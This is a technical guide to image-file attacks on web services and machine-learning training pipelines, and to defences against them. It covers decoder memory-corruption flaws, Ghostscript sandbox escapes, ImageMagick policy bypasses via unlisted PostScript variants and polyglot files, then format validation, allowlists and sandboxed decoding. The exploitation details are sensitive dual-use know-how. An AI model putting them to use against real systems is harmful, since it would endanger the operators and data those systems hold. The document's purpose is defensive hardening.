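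Hacktron's evidence about speed comes from its own research, and skilled people guided the agents throughout. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is still unusually direct, because the same team gave both models the same problem a day apart. Operators should no longer assume that an overflow is too hard to exploit if it merely crashes a decoder with ASLR enabled.

In the best-known earlier case, attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp, the standard library for the WebP image format. Google and Apple patched the flaw (CVE-2023-4863) in September 2023. When decompressing a lossless WebP, libwebp built lookup tables in a fixed-size buffer, and a crafted file could make it write past the end of the buffer. Hacktron links the flaw to Blastpass, an iPhone exploit from the spyware company NSO Group that worked without the phone's owner clicking on anything. Researchers at Citizen Lab captured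 Blastpass in use. Pillow and all the major web browsers include libwebp.

### Pillow and its many parsers

Pillow's *Security* page presents a threat model, an account of how someone could attack the library and what its users can do about it. The page counts more than 40 format parsers and about 87 C source files, and lists the outside libraries Pillow relies on, including separate ones for JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP and JPEG 2000. It warns that memory corruption in any of this code can lead to code execution, and its first recommendation is to run image processing in a sandbox.

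An operator who wants only JPEGs can still end up running the other parsers, because `Image.open()`, the function Python programs call to open a picture, chooses a parser from the file's contents and ignores its name. An attacker can therefore choose the weakest of the 40 parsers by sending a file in the format it reads and naming the file `dog.jpg`.

Updating the operating system doesn't necessarily fix the libraries either, because the ready-built packages that most people install contain their own copies. GitLab's list includes a memory overflow in the copy of OpenJPEG, the JPEG 2000 library, that Pillow had shipped since version 11.1.0. The OpenJPEG developers had corrected the code but had not yet released the fix, so even a fully patched machine remained vulnerable.

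Version 13.0.0 of Pillow, released on 16 October 2026, shows how many faults such a large collection of code can contain. GitLab (2026) counts 17 high- or critical-severity advisories in the release notes. The release also fixed a fault in writing TIFF files and another, CVE-2026-112900, that an attacker could exploit through a file's name.

The most serious flaw for anyone opening untrusted files was in Pillow's code for reading FlashPix, a 1990s format that few image collections need. FlashPix uses the same kind of container as old Microsoft Office documents and stores the picture as JPEG tiles. When decoding those tiles, Pillow could write past the end of its buffer. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that a crafted file ran an attacker's command from a single `Image.open()` call.

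The attack worked only if the machine also had olefile, an optional Python package that reads the container. Pillow does not install olefile, but another program might, perhaps to read Office documents. An operator could therefore expose the image decoder to attack by installing a package that seems unrelated to images. The lossless JPEG flaw did not require olefile, but its advisory reports only a crash. According to The Hacker News, there were no known attacks using any of the flaws fixed in version 13.0.0.

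### Image files that are programs

PostScript is a language for describing printed pages. A PNG stores a grid of colour values, but a PostScript file contains instructions, such as "draw a line from here to here", that a computer has to carry out to produce the picture. Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29510* (2024) describes PostScript as a full programming language that can perform any calculation and, unless something prevents it, open files on the machine.

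Ghostscript is the usual open-source program for running PostScript. Its `-dSAFER` option, on by default in recent versions, blocks or restricts dangerous operations such as reading files and running commands. This sandbox is part of Ghostscript, so a flaw in Ghostscript may let a file switch the sandbox off.

Image libraries can call Ghostscript even when the operator never asked for PostScript. When Pillow receives an Encapsulated PostScript (EPS) file, a type of PostScript file that holds a single picture, it starts Ghostscript as a separate program if it is installed. ImageMagick can do the same. Both libraries check the file's contents, so they can still send a PostScript file to Ghostscript if it has been renamed `dog.jpg`.

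Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai used this behaviour in an attack called Upload2Shell, or CVE-2026-125396, and published the details in November 2026. The crafted file breaks a Ghostscript routine that loads fonts. HeadTopics' *Upload2Shell* describes the fault as a confusion between data types, after which Ghostscript keeps using memory it has already released. According to iTnews (2026), the file's own error-handling code then switches off the `-dSAFER` protection in memory. The file can then run commands on the server.

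Yibelo found the flaw with the help of AI, and pwn.ai confirmed command execution in 10 products. In the webmail program Roundcube, a user only had to view an email with a disguised attachment for the attack to work. iTnews reproduced the flaw on an old version of Ghostscript, found that version 10.08.0 was not affected, and knew of no criminal use of the attack. Artifex, the company that maintains Ghostscript, fixed a related flaw in the same font-handling file in 2018. It now says it is trying to remove the internal operation that makes such flaws possible.

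Upload2Shell combines the two methods, because the attacker's program corrupts the memory of the interpreter running it. It probably worked on so many systems partly because a PostScript program can calculate and respond to errors while it runs on the target, whereas the sender of a crafted JPEG usually has to decide everything in advance.

For comparison, CVE-2026-39919, another Ghostscript flaw from the same autumn, is a conventional memory overflow that occurs when Ghostscript decodes a JPEG 2000 image inside a PDF. SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution* reports that researchers at Wordfence, a WordPress security service, built exploits for it. Mynavi News' *PDFのアップロードでサーバ乗っ取りの恐れ、Ghostscriptに深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that the exploits never ran code in 10,240 attempts against standard Linux packages, but sometimes succeeded on a server that the researchers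 had set up specially. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the score is a poor guide to how often an attack would work on a particular machine.

### Payloads that are only hidden

Hiding a program in an image is not enough to make it run. An attacker can put a program in a JPEG's comment field, add it after the end of the picture or encode it in tiny changes to the colours. A decoder without a relevant flaw treats these bytes as text, ignores them or displays them as pixels. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

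The Hacker News' *Magento PolyShell Flaw Enables Unauthenticated Uploads, RCE and Account Takeover* (2026) describes an attack on online shops that run on Magento. An attacker could upload code disguised as an image, and the shop would save it in a folder on the server. If the web server was badly configured, requesting the file made the server execute it as a PHP script, without involving an image decoder.

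Such a file could sit in a training corpus indefinitely without affecting the decoder, the loader or the model. It would become dangerous if someone later put the original files on a web server that executes scripts, for example to let colleagues browse the dataset.

PostScript disguised as a JPEG is also code in a file with an image's name, but the image library itself starts the interpreter. A flaw in ExifTool, a popular program for reading image metadata, similarly made the tool itself run an attacker's code. IT-Online's *Command injection vulnerability in ExifTool targets macOS users* (2026) reports that an attacker could put commands in a PNG's metadata and that ExifTool, used in a certain way on a Mac, would run them. The attack did not require decoding the picture or corrupting memory. Version 13.50 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-3102. A pipeline that reads metadata therefore has to treat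 the metadata reader as another program that an attacker could take over.

An operator assessing a suspicious file should ask which program would have to open it for the code to run. The file threatens the pipeline if the pipeline uses that program. Searching for hidden programs is a poor way to find exploits, because a file that overflows a buffer may contain no recognisable program, only an unusual combination of sizes and some odd pixel values.

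### From web services to training pipelines

In most of these cases, researchers reached their targets by uploading files. A training pipeline fetches files itself, so an attacker doesn't need to upload anything to it. One of the Upload2Shell targets was similar. According to iTnews, an attacker could get Google's document-processing system to handle a file hosted on the attacker's own server, without signing in, until Google closed that route on 10 November.

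Machine-learning software inherits flaws from the image libraries it uses. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested OpenCV by fuzzing, which means running a program on many slightly altered files and recording which ones make it fail. They collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, most of them valid pictures that other software could display. Two of the underlying flaws, CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517, corrupted memory, and the researchers judged that the first could give an attacker control of the program.

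As a simple defence, they also tried opening each image with Python's imaging library first and discarding any that failed. Only 7 of the 3,197 images got through, or 0.22% (the paper prints 0.0022%). The check worked well against those particular crashes, but it opens every untrusted file with a second decoder. In 2026, a version of Pillow older than 13.0.0 could have let an attacker take over the machine during the check.

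In another experiment in the paper, the researchers used a crafted archive to corrupt the memory of Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families. With ASLR switched off, they overwrote the numbers Malheur had already calculated for other samples. If an image decoder shared memory with a training program, a similar flaw might let one crafted picture alter other people's pictures or captions without running any commands. The result would resemble data poisoning, but inspecting the stored files would not reveal the changes.

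How far the 2026 flaws threaten a particular pipeline depends on the software it uses:

| Flaw | When a pipeline is exposed | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| libheif (HEIF Heist) | It decodes HEIF or AVIF with a vulnerable libheif | Code execution at several services, sometimes after thousands of uploads |
| FlashPix in Pillow | It opens original files with Pillow before 13.0.0, and olefile is installed | A command run from one file |
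| Lossless JPEG in Pillow | It makes thumbnails of original files with Pillow before 13.0.0 | A crash |
| Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396 | Pillow or ImageMagick can call an unpatched Ghostscript | Commands run in 10 products |
| Ghostscript CVE-2026-39919 | It sends PDFs to an unpatched Ghostscript | Code execution on a specially prepared server only |
| ExifTool CVE-2026-3102 | It reads metadata with ExifTool 13.49 or earlier on a Mac | Commands run from a PNG's metadata |

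img2dataset re-encodes images by default, so neither a FlashPix nor a PostScript file should reach the training loader intact. If the operator has turned re-encoding off and the loader opens the original files with Pillow, Pillow will choose the parser from each file's contents, despite the .jpg extension. Either file could then be used to attack the training machine.

The main difficulty for an attacker is that a training pipeline gives little feedback. Hacktron could upload an image, see how the server reacted and adjust the next one, since a website may return a thumbnail, an error message or a recognisable failure. A crawler returns nothing, and weeks may pass before anyone decodes the file again for training.

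The attacker does get some information from the crawler's requests. The attacker can infer from img2dataset's default user agent that the operator is probably using that tool, and therefore that OpenCV will probably decode the file. If a worker crashes and the operator restarts the job, the attacker's server may receive requests for the same images again.

An attacker can also make up for a lack of feedback with numbers. In 2023, control of about 40,000 LAION-400M images cost $60 a year. Suppose that a crafted file works blindly once in 10,000 attempts and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 40,000 copies succeeds is

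1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^40,000 ≈ 98%.

Real attempts are not independent, since every copy fails if the operator's decoder lacks the flaw. The 1-in-10,000 figure also can't be derived from Hacktron's successes after thousands of uploads, because the researchers were learning as they went. And 10,240 failures against Ghostscript don't prove that such an exploit is harmless at this scale, because by the 3/n rule for audits they are still consistent with a success rate of about one in 3,400.

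FlashPix and Upload2Shell pose a different concern because the published demonstrations didn't need a long series of attempts or a reply from the target. An operator can avoid both attacks by identifying each file's real format before Pillow or ImageMagick opens it, and keeping the formats these attacks use away from both libraries.

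## Checking a file's format from its content

A pipeline that collects photographs needs JPEG and PNG, and perhaps WebP, but not FlashPix or PostScript. It can avoid attacks through the formats it doesn't need by identifying each file's format before a decoder opens it. The checks range from reading the file's name to parsing its structure from the first byte to the last.

### Names, declared types and signatures

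A file's extension is weak evidence of its format, because whoever runs the server chooses it and it need not match the file's contents. The same person controls the Content-Type header, which declares the response's format, such as `image/jpeg`. Checking the extension and header can still save work. For example, if the header is `text/html`, the crawler is probably receiving an error page and can close the connection before downloading the rest. But neither check helps against exploits, because an attacker will give a crafted file a suitable name and header.

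A file signature is a sequence of bytes in the file that identifies its format. Pompelmi's *Polyglot magic*, a documentation page for an upload scanner, lists the eight bytes at the start of a PNG (89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A in hexadecimal) and the three at the start of a JPEG (FF D8 FF). Checking a file's first bytes against these signatures takes almost no time and catches most accidental errors, such as an HTML page saved as `dog.jpg`.

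*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) tested three signature-based tools on 113 file types, with about 10,000 files of most types. All three had an F1 score of 100% on JPEG and PNG. F1 combines precision (the share of files given a label that are actually of that type) and recall (the share of files of a type that are given the correct label). The perfect scores are partly due to the team having already used signatures to remove mislabelled files from the test set.

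A matching signature shows only that the first few bytes are right, and an attacker can copy those from any picture. Checking the signature is still useful because Pillow and similar libraries use the same bytes to choose a parser. A pipeline that accepts only the signatures it needs can keep files away from most of Pillow's 40 parsers, provided its check agrees with Pillow's.

Agreement is harder to ensure with a general identification tool. Trail of Bits' *libmagic* (2022) describes an attempt to reimplement libmagic, the library of signature rules behind the `file` command. Some rules were ambiguous and others used undocumented syntax, so the developers had to infer the rules' meaning from the program's behaviour.

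The names that tools give to file types can also change between versions. Fratantonio and colleagues found that two versions of `file` used different names for Windows programs. A pipeline that rejected these programs by their old name would start accepting them after an update, whereas one that accepts only `image/jpeg` and `image/png` would at worst start rejecting valid images. For two or three formats, it is simpler to check the opening bytes directly.

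### What Magika adds

Magika is a small neural network that Google trained to identify file types from examples instead of hand-written rules. The version in the 2024 paper reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and returns the most probable type. It averaged 99% F1 across 113 file types, while the best older tool averaged 88% on the types it supported. Most of the improvement was in text formats such as program code, and there was no room for improvement on JPEG and PNG.

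Google released the first stable version of Magika in November 2025 (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025). It supports more than 200 file types, and its engine was rewritten in Rust. Google's *Magika* page on GitHub reports average precision and recall of about 99%. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (September 2026) still cites it as an example of the state of the art. According to slides from the security conference hack.lu (2025), the newer model reads only the first and last 1,024 bytes, so nothing in the middle of a longer file can affect its result.

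Magika was not designed to withstand deliberate deception. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing 13 bytes misled it in 90% of cases. Against a hardened version now used in Gmail, even a strong attacker succeeds at most about 20% of the time.

An image pipeline is therefore better off using signatures to decide what to accept and Magika to sort what it rejects. Magika scored 94% on HTML, against 81% for the best older tool, so it can help an operator count how many rejected files were error pages and how many were something more unusual. At the paper's 5.77 milliseconds per file, running it on all 5.8 billion LAION-5B images would take about 390 core-days, more than half the time img2dataset needs for its entire job. Running it only on rejected files would take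 far less time.

### Following the structure to the end

A structural check reads the file's own account of its layout and tests whether the parts fit together. PNG is well suited to this, because after the signature it consists entirely of chunks with stated lengths. A validator can check one as follows:

1. It compares the first eight bytes with the PNG signature.
2. It reads the first chunk, which must be a 13-byte header of type IHDR containing the width, height and colour format.
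3. It reads each chunk's length and makes sure that the chunk fits in the rest of the file. It also recomputes the checksum at the end of the chunk and compares the two values.
4. It moves to the next chunk by skipping the stated length plus 12 bytes, which hold the length itself, the chunk's type and the checksum.
5. At the closing IEND chunk, which must be empty, it stops and rejects the file if any bytes remain.

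The checksums detect accidental damage, such as a corrupted download, but not an attack, because anyone who builds a file can compute the correct values for it.

The validator can also test whether the header is plausible without decompressing the picture. A PNG with 800 rows of 1,000 pixels, three channels and one byte per value expands to

800 × (1 + 3,000) = 2,400,800 bytes,

because PNG stores one extra byte before each row. PNG's compression method can shrink data by a factor of at most about 1,032, so a file with fewer than about 2,300 bytes of compressed data cannot contain the whole picture. The toy decoder's crafted file, which declared more than four billion bytes, would fail this test as a PNG unless the attacker padded it to more than 4 MB.

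JPEG is harder to check because it has no checksums and only part of the file is divided into segments with stated lengths. The compressed picture data has no stated length, so the validator has to scan it for an FF byte followed by a value that marks the start of another segment or the end of the image. The end marker is FF D9, but searching the whole file for those two bytes can find the wrong marker, because a photograph's EXIF data often includes a thumbnail, which is a small JPEG with its own end marker.

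Some harmless images fail a strict format check. Certain phones store a short video or a second image after the main photograph, and other files are damaged, although many decoders can still display them at least partly. Operators should measure the rejection rate on a sample before turning the check on, but they can usually do without these images.

A file that passes a structural check has consistent lengths and no data after the end of the image. Its compressed data may still be malicious, because the check doesn't decompress it.

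### Making the decoder follow the check

These checks achieve little if the decoder then makes its own choice of format, as Pillow does by default. Callers can prevent this by passing a list of formats:

`Image.open(file, formats=["JPEG", "PNG"])`

Pillow then tries only those two parsers and raises an error if neither recognises the file. The list applies only to that call, so the training loader and any script that later opens the original files must pass it too. Pillow's developers also recommend checking the signature separately beforehand. They advise against removing unwanted parsers from Pillow's internal registry as a security measure, because the library has no stable public interface for doing so.

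OpenCV, which img2dataset uses, also selects a decoder from a file's opening bytes. An operator can check the signature immediately before calling OpenCV, or compile OpenCV without support for unwanted formats. Calling a JPEG-only library directly is a stricter limit on which decoder runs, because such a library has no TIFF or EPS parser.

Until August 2026, WordPress relied mostly on a file's extension to identify its format, while ImageMagick, the image-processing software, looked at the file's contents (Jong, 2026, *When a PNG Isn't a PNG*). If a user uploaded PostScript as `holiday.png`, ImageMagick could pass it to Ghostscript. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65640* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needed an account that could upload files, and the server had to have Ghostscript installed.

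WordPress's normal upload page compared a file's name with its contents, but an older interface for publishing remotely and the code that extracts cover art from MP3 files did not. The developers fixed the flaw by adding a check to the function that every route uses to pass files to ImageMagick. A training pipeline could have a similar gap if, for example, retried downloads went through different code from first attempts.

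The decoder must also receive the same bytes that passed the check. If the pipeline checks one download and then downloads the file again for decoding, the server can send a different file.

ImageMagick lets a caller force a format by putting the format's name before the filename, so an attacker who controls the filename may be able to choose the decoder. The WordPress fix checks for these prefixes. A crawler can avoid the problem by ignoring the name in the URL and naming every file itself, for instance with a serial number.

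### Blocklists and the ImageMagick bypasses

A policy file controls which formats ImageMagick may read and write. In 2026 pwn.ai, which later disclosed Upload2Shell, published several ways around commonly used policies. Hadrian's *ImageMagick zero-days bypass multiple security policies* (2026) explains that Ubuntu's default policy was a blocklist that included PostScript and EPS but not EPSI, EPI or EPSF, three closely related format names that ImageMagick also passes to Ghostscript.

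The researchers also found that a small change to a file's opening bytes stopped ImageMagick from recognising it as PostScript, although Ghostscript still ran it normally. The policy depended on the format ImageMagick detected.

Stricter policies had gaps too. ImageMagick's "limited" policy, recommended for production use, blocked PostScript but not PDF, although ImageMagick uses Ghostscript to process both. None of the blocklists named EPT, an EPS file with a built-in preview. Even the "secure" policy, which stops ImageMagick from starting outside programs, failed on systems such as Amazon Linux, where ImageMagick loads Ghostscript as a library in its own process.

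Updating ImageMagick did not reliably fix the problem. Hackread's *ImageMagick Zero-Day Alert* reports that some versions received a fix in November 2025 that was not labelled as a security update. According to heise online's *AI finds critical ImageMagick vulnerabilities in default configurations*, the developers had fixed the EPT problem without a CVE, and Ubuntu 22.04 never received the fix.

Reports differ on how serious the findings were. Hackread and heise online describe remote code execution, while Hadrian describes files written to the server's temporary folder, which could lead to code execution in some applications. Hadrian reproduced the attacks with an unmodified copy of Ghostscript and noted that Ubuntu's patched package blocks those writes. An attacker could still have read private files on the server, because that part of the attack used SVG, a text-based image format, and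 did not need Ghostscript.

The failures come from trying to name everything dangerous. An allowlist avoids this by refusing all formats and then admitting the few that the pipeline needs. Doyensec's *ImageMagick Security Policy Evaluator* (2023) recommends this approach, which became possible in version 6.9.7-7, when ImageMagick began to apply the last matching rule. For a pipeline that only reads JPEG and PNG, the central rules would be:

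```
<policy domain="coder" rights="none" pattern="*" />
<policy domain="coder" rights="read" pattern="{JPEG,PNG}" />
```

The rules refuse EPSI, EPI, EPSF, PDF and EPT without naming them. They would also refuse related formats added to ImageMagick in the future. A pipeline that uses ImageMagick to write files needs another rule for its output format.

Operators should read the rules in an ImageMagick security policy and not rely on its name, because versions of the "websafe" policy differ. ImageMagick's *Security Policy* page describes the policy as permitting only GIF, JPEG and PNG. According to a comment in the example web-safe policy on the same page, however, the example does not restrict ImageMagick to an allowlist of formats. Another copy from ImageMagick has an allowlist that also includes BMP, TIFF and WebP. The command `magick identify -list policy` shows the rules in force.

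An allowlist can also be too broad. Synacktiv's *Playing with ImageTragick like it's 2016* shows a Ruby upload tool configured to accept PDF and any declared type that begins with `image/`. That prefix covers SVG and TIFF, so the tool accepts much more than photographs. Synacktiv also warns that checking a file's contents is not enough if ImageMagick's policy remains permissive, because one file can match more than one format.

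### Files with two formats

A polyglot is a single file that is valid in two or more formats. A program for one format opens it as a picture, for example, while another opens the same bytes as an archive. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, describe four ways to combine files, using a classification by the researcher Ange Albertini:

| Construction | Where the second file is | Whether a structural check of the image finds it |
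|---|---|---|
| Stack | After the end of the first file | Yes, because bytes remain after the end of the picture |
| Parasite | In a comment area of the first file | Only if the check refuses or inspects comments |
| Zipper | Each file is partly inside the other's comment areas | Only if the check refuses comments or finds bytes after the end |
| Cavity | In padding that the first file's format leaves unused | Usually, in the PNG case below |

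Stacks work because programs start reading different formats at different places. An image decoder starts at the beginning of the file and stops when the picture ends. A program that opens ZIP archives looks for the list of contents at the end of the file and can ignore whatever comes before the archive.

Zippers and cavities are uncommon. Among the formats Koch and colleagues tried, cavities worked only with ISO disc images, which they could combine with PNGs, GIFs or Windows programs. An ISO image leaves its first 32,768 bytes unused, which is enough room for a small PNG. The rest of the disc image then follows the end of the PNG, where a structural check will detect it.

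To find out whether attackers use polyglots, the team searched security reports between November 2022 and January 2023. It found 15 attack chains (sequences of steps in real attacks) that included a polyglot, and obtained 30 polyglot files. According to the team's list of samples, 16 of the 30 combined an image with a script or an archive, and ten of those 16 carried PHP code. Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) reports that polyglots have become more common in attacks in recent years but doesn't give a count.

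The survey included only cases that had already been reported, so it shows that attackers find these files useful but not how many are on the web. The attacks also relied on another program to open the hidden part, so a polyglot, like any other hidden payload, is harmless until a program treats it as the second format.

### Detecting polyglots

Koch and colleagues built a large test collection modelled on the attacks they had found. The best existing tool had an F1 score of 93.32% at distinguishing polyglots from ordinary files, and the team's own neural network, PolyConv, scored 99.20%. The conference version of the paper, *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025), reports the same result for PolyConv.

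These scores need careful reading, because the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would have had perfect recall and a precision of 95.5%, for an F1 score of

2 × 0.955 × 1 ÷ (0.955 + 1) ≈ 97.7%.

PolyConv's score of 99.20% is higher than the best existing tool's, but by itself it is consistent with anything from no false alarms to false alarms on about a third of the ordinary files. A separate measure that covers every possible cut-off was 0.99998 out of 1, so the real false-alarm rate is probably much lower than a third. An operator would still have to measure that rate on ordinary web images, where polyglots are so rare that even a low rate would produce far more false alarms than detections.

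Koch and colleagues name two other limits of PolyConv. It may not work on formats missing from its training data, and it can miss a second file that lies beyond the part of the input it can read. They tried reading only the beginning and end of large files, but an attacker could still evade detection by hiding the second file near the middle.

Magika doesn't solve this problem. It returns a single label for each file, and Fratantonio and colleagues left measuring its accuracy on polyglots to future work.

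Searching the file for a second signature takes less computation but is less precise. Pompelmi's scanner marks a file as suspicious if, for example, it finds an image signature at the beginning and a ZIP signature further in. Short signatures also occur by chance in compressed data. The signature of gzip, another compression format, is only two bytes long, so it would appear by chance about twice on average in a 130 KB picture (130,000 ÷ 65,536). ZIP's four-byte signature would appear by chance in about one such picture in 33,000.

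A pipeline that accepts only JPEG and PNG can use a simpler structural check, which parses the image and rejects the file if any bytes follow the end of the picture. Unlike PolyConv and signature searches, this check doesn't have to recognise the hidden format, so it catches appended data in an unknown format as well as an appended ZIP archive.

### A JPEG with an archive at the end

One of the 30 samples was a JPEG combined with a ZIP archive, from the SyncCrypt malware. Suppose that a crawler downloads a file of the same type, made of a 130,000-byte photograph followed by a 40,000-byte archive. The checks would give these results:

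| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Accepted | The name ends in .jpg |
| Declared type | Accepted | The server sends `image/jpeg` |
| Signature | Accepted | The file begins with FF D8 FF |
| Magika | Uncertain | It reads part of a JPEG at the start and part of a ZIP at the end, but returns one label |
| PolyConv | Probably rejected | The team's study covered this combination |
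| Structural check | Rejected | The picture ends after 130,000 bytes, leaving 40,000 |
| Pillow, limited to JPEG | Opened | The decoder reads the photograph and ignores the archive |

Limiting Pillow to JPEG prevents the file from reaching any other parser, but it cannot detect the archive.

The structural check detects the archive here because it comes after the picture. A JPEG comment can hold up to 65,533 bytes, so the same archive could fit inside one. The lengths would then be consistent and no bytes would remain at the end, so the validator would have to reject comments as well to catch the file. Some other metadata segments can also hold arbitrary data, and rejecting every file that contains them would discard many ordinary photographs. Removing the extra data is usually more practical.

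### What a narrow validator is worth

A file can follow its format's specification and still trigger a bug in the decoder, as did most of the images that crashed OpenCV and the lossless JPEGs that overflowed Pillow's thumbnail buffer. The values that triggered the libwebp flaw were inside the compressed image data, which a structural check doesn't read.

A validator could also decompress the picture and examine the result, but it would then do most of what a decoder does and could make the same kinds of mistakes. Even tools that only identify files can fail on unusual ones. Fratantonio and colleagues had to replace a sample archive in their speed tests because it made exiftool 12.65 hang indefinitely.

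Writing the validator in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes the most dangerous type of mistake. If ordinary Rust code tries to read or write outside a block of memory, the program stops with an error instead of corrupting other data. The validator can still hang, use too much memory or accept a bad file, and the protection doesn't cover any C or C++ libraries it calls. For example, Magika's engine is written in Rust, but it runs its model with ONNX Runtime, which is mostly C++.

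The validator becomes more useful if it accepts only a small part of each format. For photographs, reasonable rules might be:

- **JPEG:** exactly one frame header (the segment with the picture's dimensions), ordinary baseline or progressive compression, 8 bits per colour value, and one or three channels.
- **PNG:** exactly one header, 8 bits per colour value, and only the chunk types needed to display the picture.
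- **Both:** dimensions within the pipeline's limits, consistent lengths, and nothing after the end.

A JPEG's frame header begins with a marker that identifies the compression method, so the validator can reject a lossless JPEG without decoding it. This check would have kept lossless JPEGs from reaching Pillow's faulty thumbnail code. The PNG rule would have stopped the 16-bit files that crashed torchvision. The faults remain in the decoders, but the accepted files never reach the faulty code.

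Narrow rules also make it less likely that two parsers will read the same file differently. Kaspersky describes an experiment in which researchers joined two ZIP archives. Some programs showed the contents of the first archive, some showed the second, and others combined them. A JPEG with two frame headers could cause a similar problem, because the validator might take the dimensions from one header and the decoder from the other. The validator should reject such a file rather than guess which header the decoder will use.

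These rules can be short enough for one person to review, particularly if the validator does no decompression. An attacker then has to find a fault in the JPEG or PNG decoder that an ordinary-looking file of that format can trigger. Such faults do occur, and a validator that does no decompression would let through the compressed data that triggers them without reading it.

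## Decoding in isolation, with limits and current software

Because a narrow validator doesn't read the compressed data, the first decode remains the most dangerous step in the pipeline. Updating the decoder removes known faults, but operators should also assume that a crafted file will eventually take control of it, and should give the decoder access to as little as possible.

### A worker that only returns pixels

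A safer design than img2dataset's single process moves decoding into a separate one, called a worker here, which receives a file's bytes and returns pixels:

1. The downloader, which has internet access, saves the file and checks its size and format but never decodes it.
2. A supervising program starts a worker. The worker loads its decoder, then gives up its permissions before reading any of the file.
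3. The supervisor sends the file's bytes through a pipe, a one-way channel between two processes.
4. The worker decodes the picture and sends back its width, height and pixels.
5. The supervisor checks that the dimensions are within its limits and that exactly width × height × 3 bytes of pixels have arrived.
6. The supervisor ends the worker.

In step 2, a Linux process can give up permissions using two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Seccomp restricts which system calls (requests to the kernel) the process can make, and Landlock restricts which files and network ports it can use. Once a decoder has loaded its libraries, it needs to do little more than read from one pipe, write to another, allocate memory and exit.

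Without a network connection, an attacker who controls the worker cannot download more tools, send data out or fetch the cloud machine's credentials. The attacker also cannot overwrite finished shards if the worker has no storage credentials. A worker can inherit its supervisor's open files and any passwords in its environment variables, so the supervisor has to withhold both. A read-only file system keeps the attacker from leaving a modified decoder for the next worker. Some Pillow functions write pixels to temporary files, which an error can leave behind, according to the Pillow project. A worker that needs temporary storage should have a small private area that is deleted when the worker exits.

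The supervisor also has to treat the worker's reply as untrusted. Python's standard multiprocessing module sends objects between processes as pickles, which can run code when loaded, so a compromised worker could use its reply to take over the supervisor. Sending two fixed-size numbers followed by raw pixels instead avoids this.

In this design, an attacker who takes over a worker can still return false pixels for the crafted image, but gains almost nothing by doing so, because the attacker could have put the same pixels in an ordinary JPEG.

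### What an attacker still has to break

Operators can confine a worker in several ways, which differ in how much software stands between the attacker and the rest of the machine.

A process sandbox runs the worker on the machine's own kernel but restricts what it can ask the kernel to do. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one from Landlock and seccomp to run code for AI agents. It doesn't need administrator rights, and it added about 5 ms to a program's startup on a six-core workstation. To escape, an attacker needs a kernel flaw that the permitted system calls can reach. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

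A container, such as a Docker container, gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host machine's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, cite a finding that Docker by default blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls, and say this is still true. A decoder needs far fewer calls than Docker allows, so a default container can be a weaker barrier than a process sandbox made for decoding, even though the container takes longer to start.

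gVisor, a Google program, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how a component called the Sentry answers most of the container's system calls itself, while another, the Gofer, handles files. This makes each system call slower, but a decoder spends most of its time calculating and should suffer less than a program that opens many files. gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files on the host, so operators should still avoid giving workers shared storage.

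A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The best known is Firecracker, which runs Amazon's Lambda service. An attacker usually has to break the kernel inside the virtual machine, then break Firecracker, then get past the restrictions on the Firecracker process.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose runtime confines a program to its own region of memory. RLBox, a framework developed for Firefox, can use it to isolate a C library inside a larger program. A decoder isolated this way can corrupt its own region but not the program's other data. To reach that data, an attacker has to find a flaw in the confinement or in how the program uses the values the decoder returns.

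*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) measured RLBox with Firefox's image decoders. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) timed Firecracker against Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime. The table combines startup times from both papers with those Wang and Zheng give for the other tools. The machines and test programs differed, so only the large differences are meaningful.

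| Isolation | What an attacker must break after taking over the decoder | Startup time |
|---|---|---|
| RLBox inside the program | The memory confinement, or the program's checks on returned values | about 1 ms |
| RLBox with a separate process | The process restrictions or the kernel | about 2 ms |
| Sandlock | The kernel, through the permitted system calls | about 5 ms |
| Wasmtime | The WebAssembly runtime or its compiler | 5.6 ms for a trivial program, 188 ms for image processing |
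| Firecracker | The inner kernel, Firecracker and its restrictions | 94–96 ms, or about 30 ms if partly set up in advance |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the machine's kernel | about 200 ms |
| Docker | The kernel or the container software | about 300 ms |

Wasmtime needed 188 ms for image processing because it compiled the program at each start. Saving the compiled code avoids most of that delay. The processing itself took 149 ms in Wasmtime and 101 ms in Firecracker.

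None of these barriers is free of flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the vulnerabilities published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026. runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, had four, all of which they classed as escapes. gVisor had three, none of them escapes. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM, had two each, and three of those four could help an attacker reach the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500. Containers and process sandboxes rely on that kernel, so the flaws that an ordinary program can trigger matter most for them. A third microVM, libkrun, had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking because few people seem to have looked for flaws in it.

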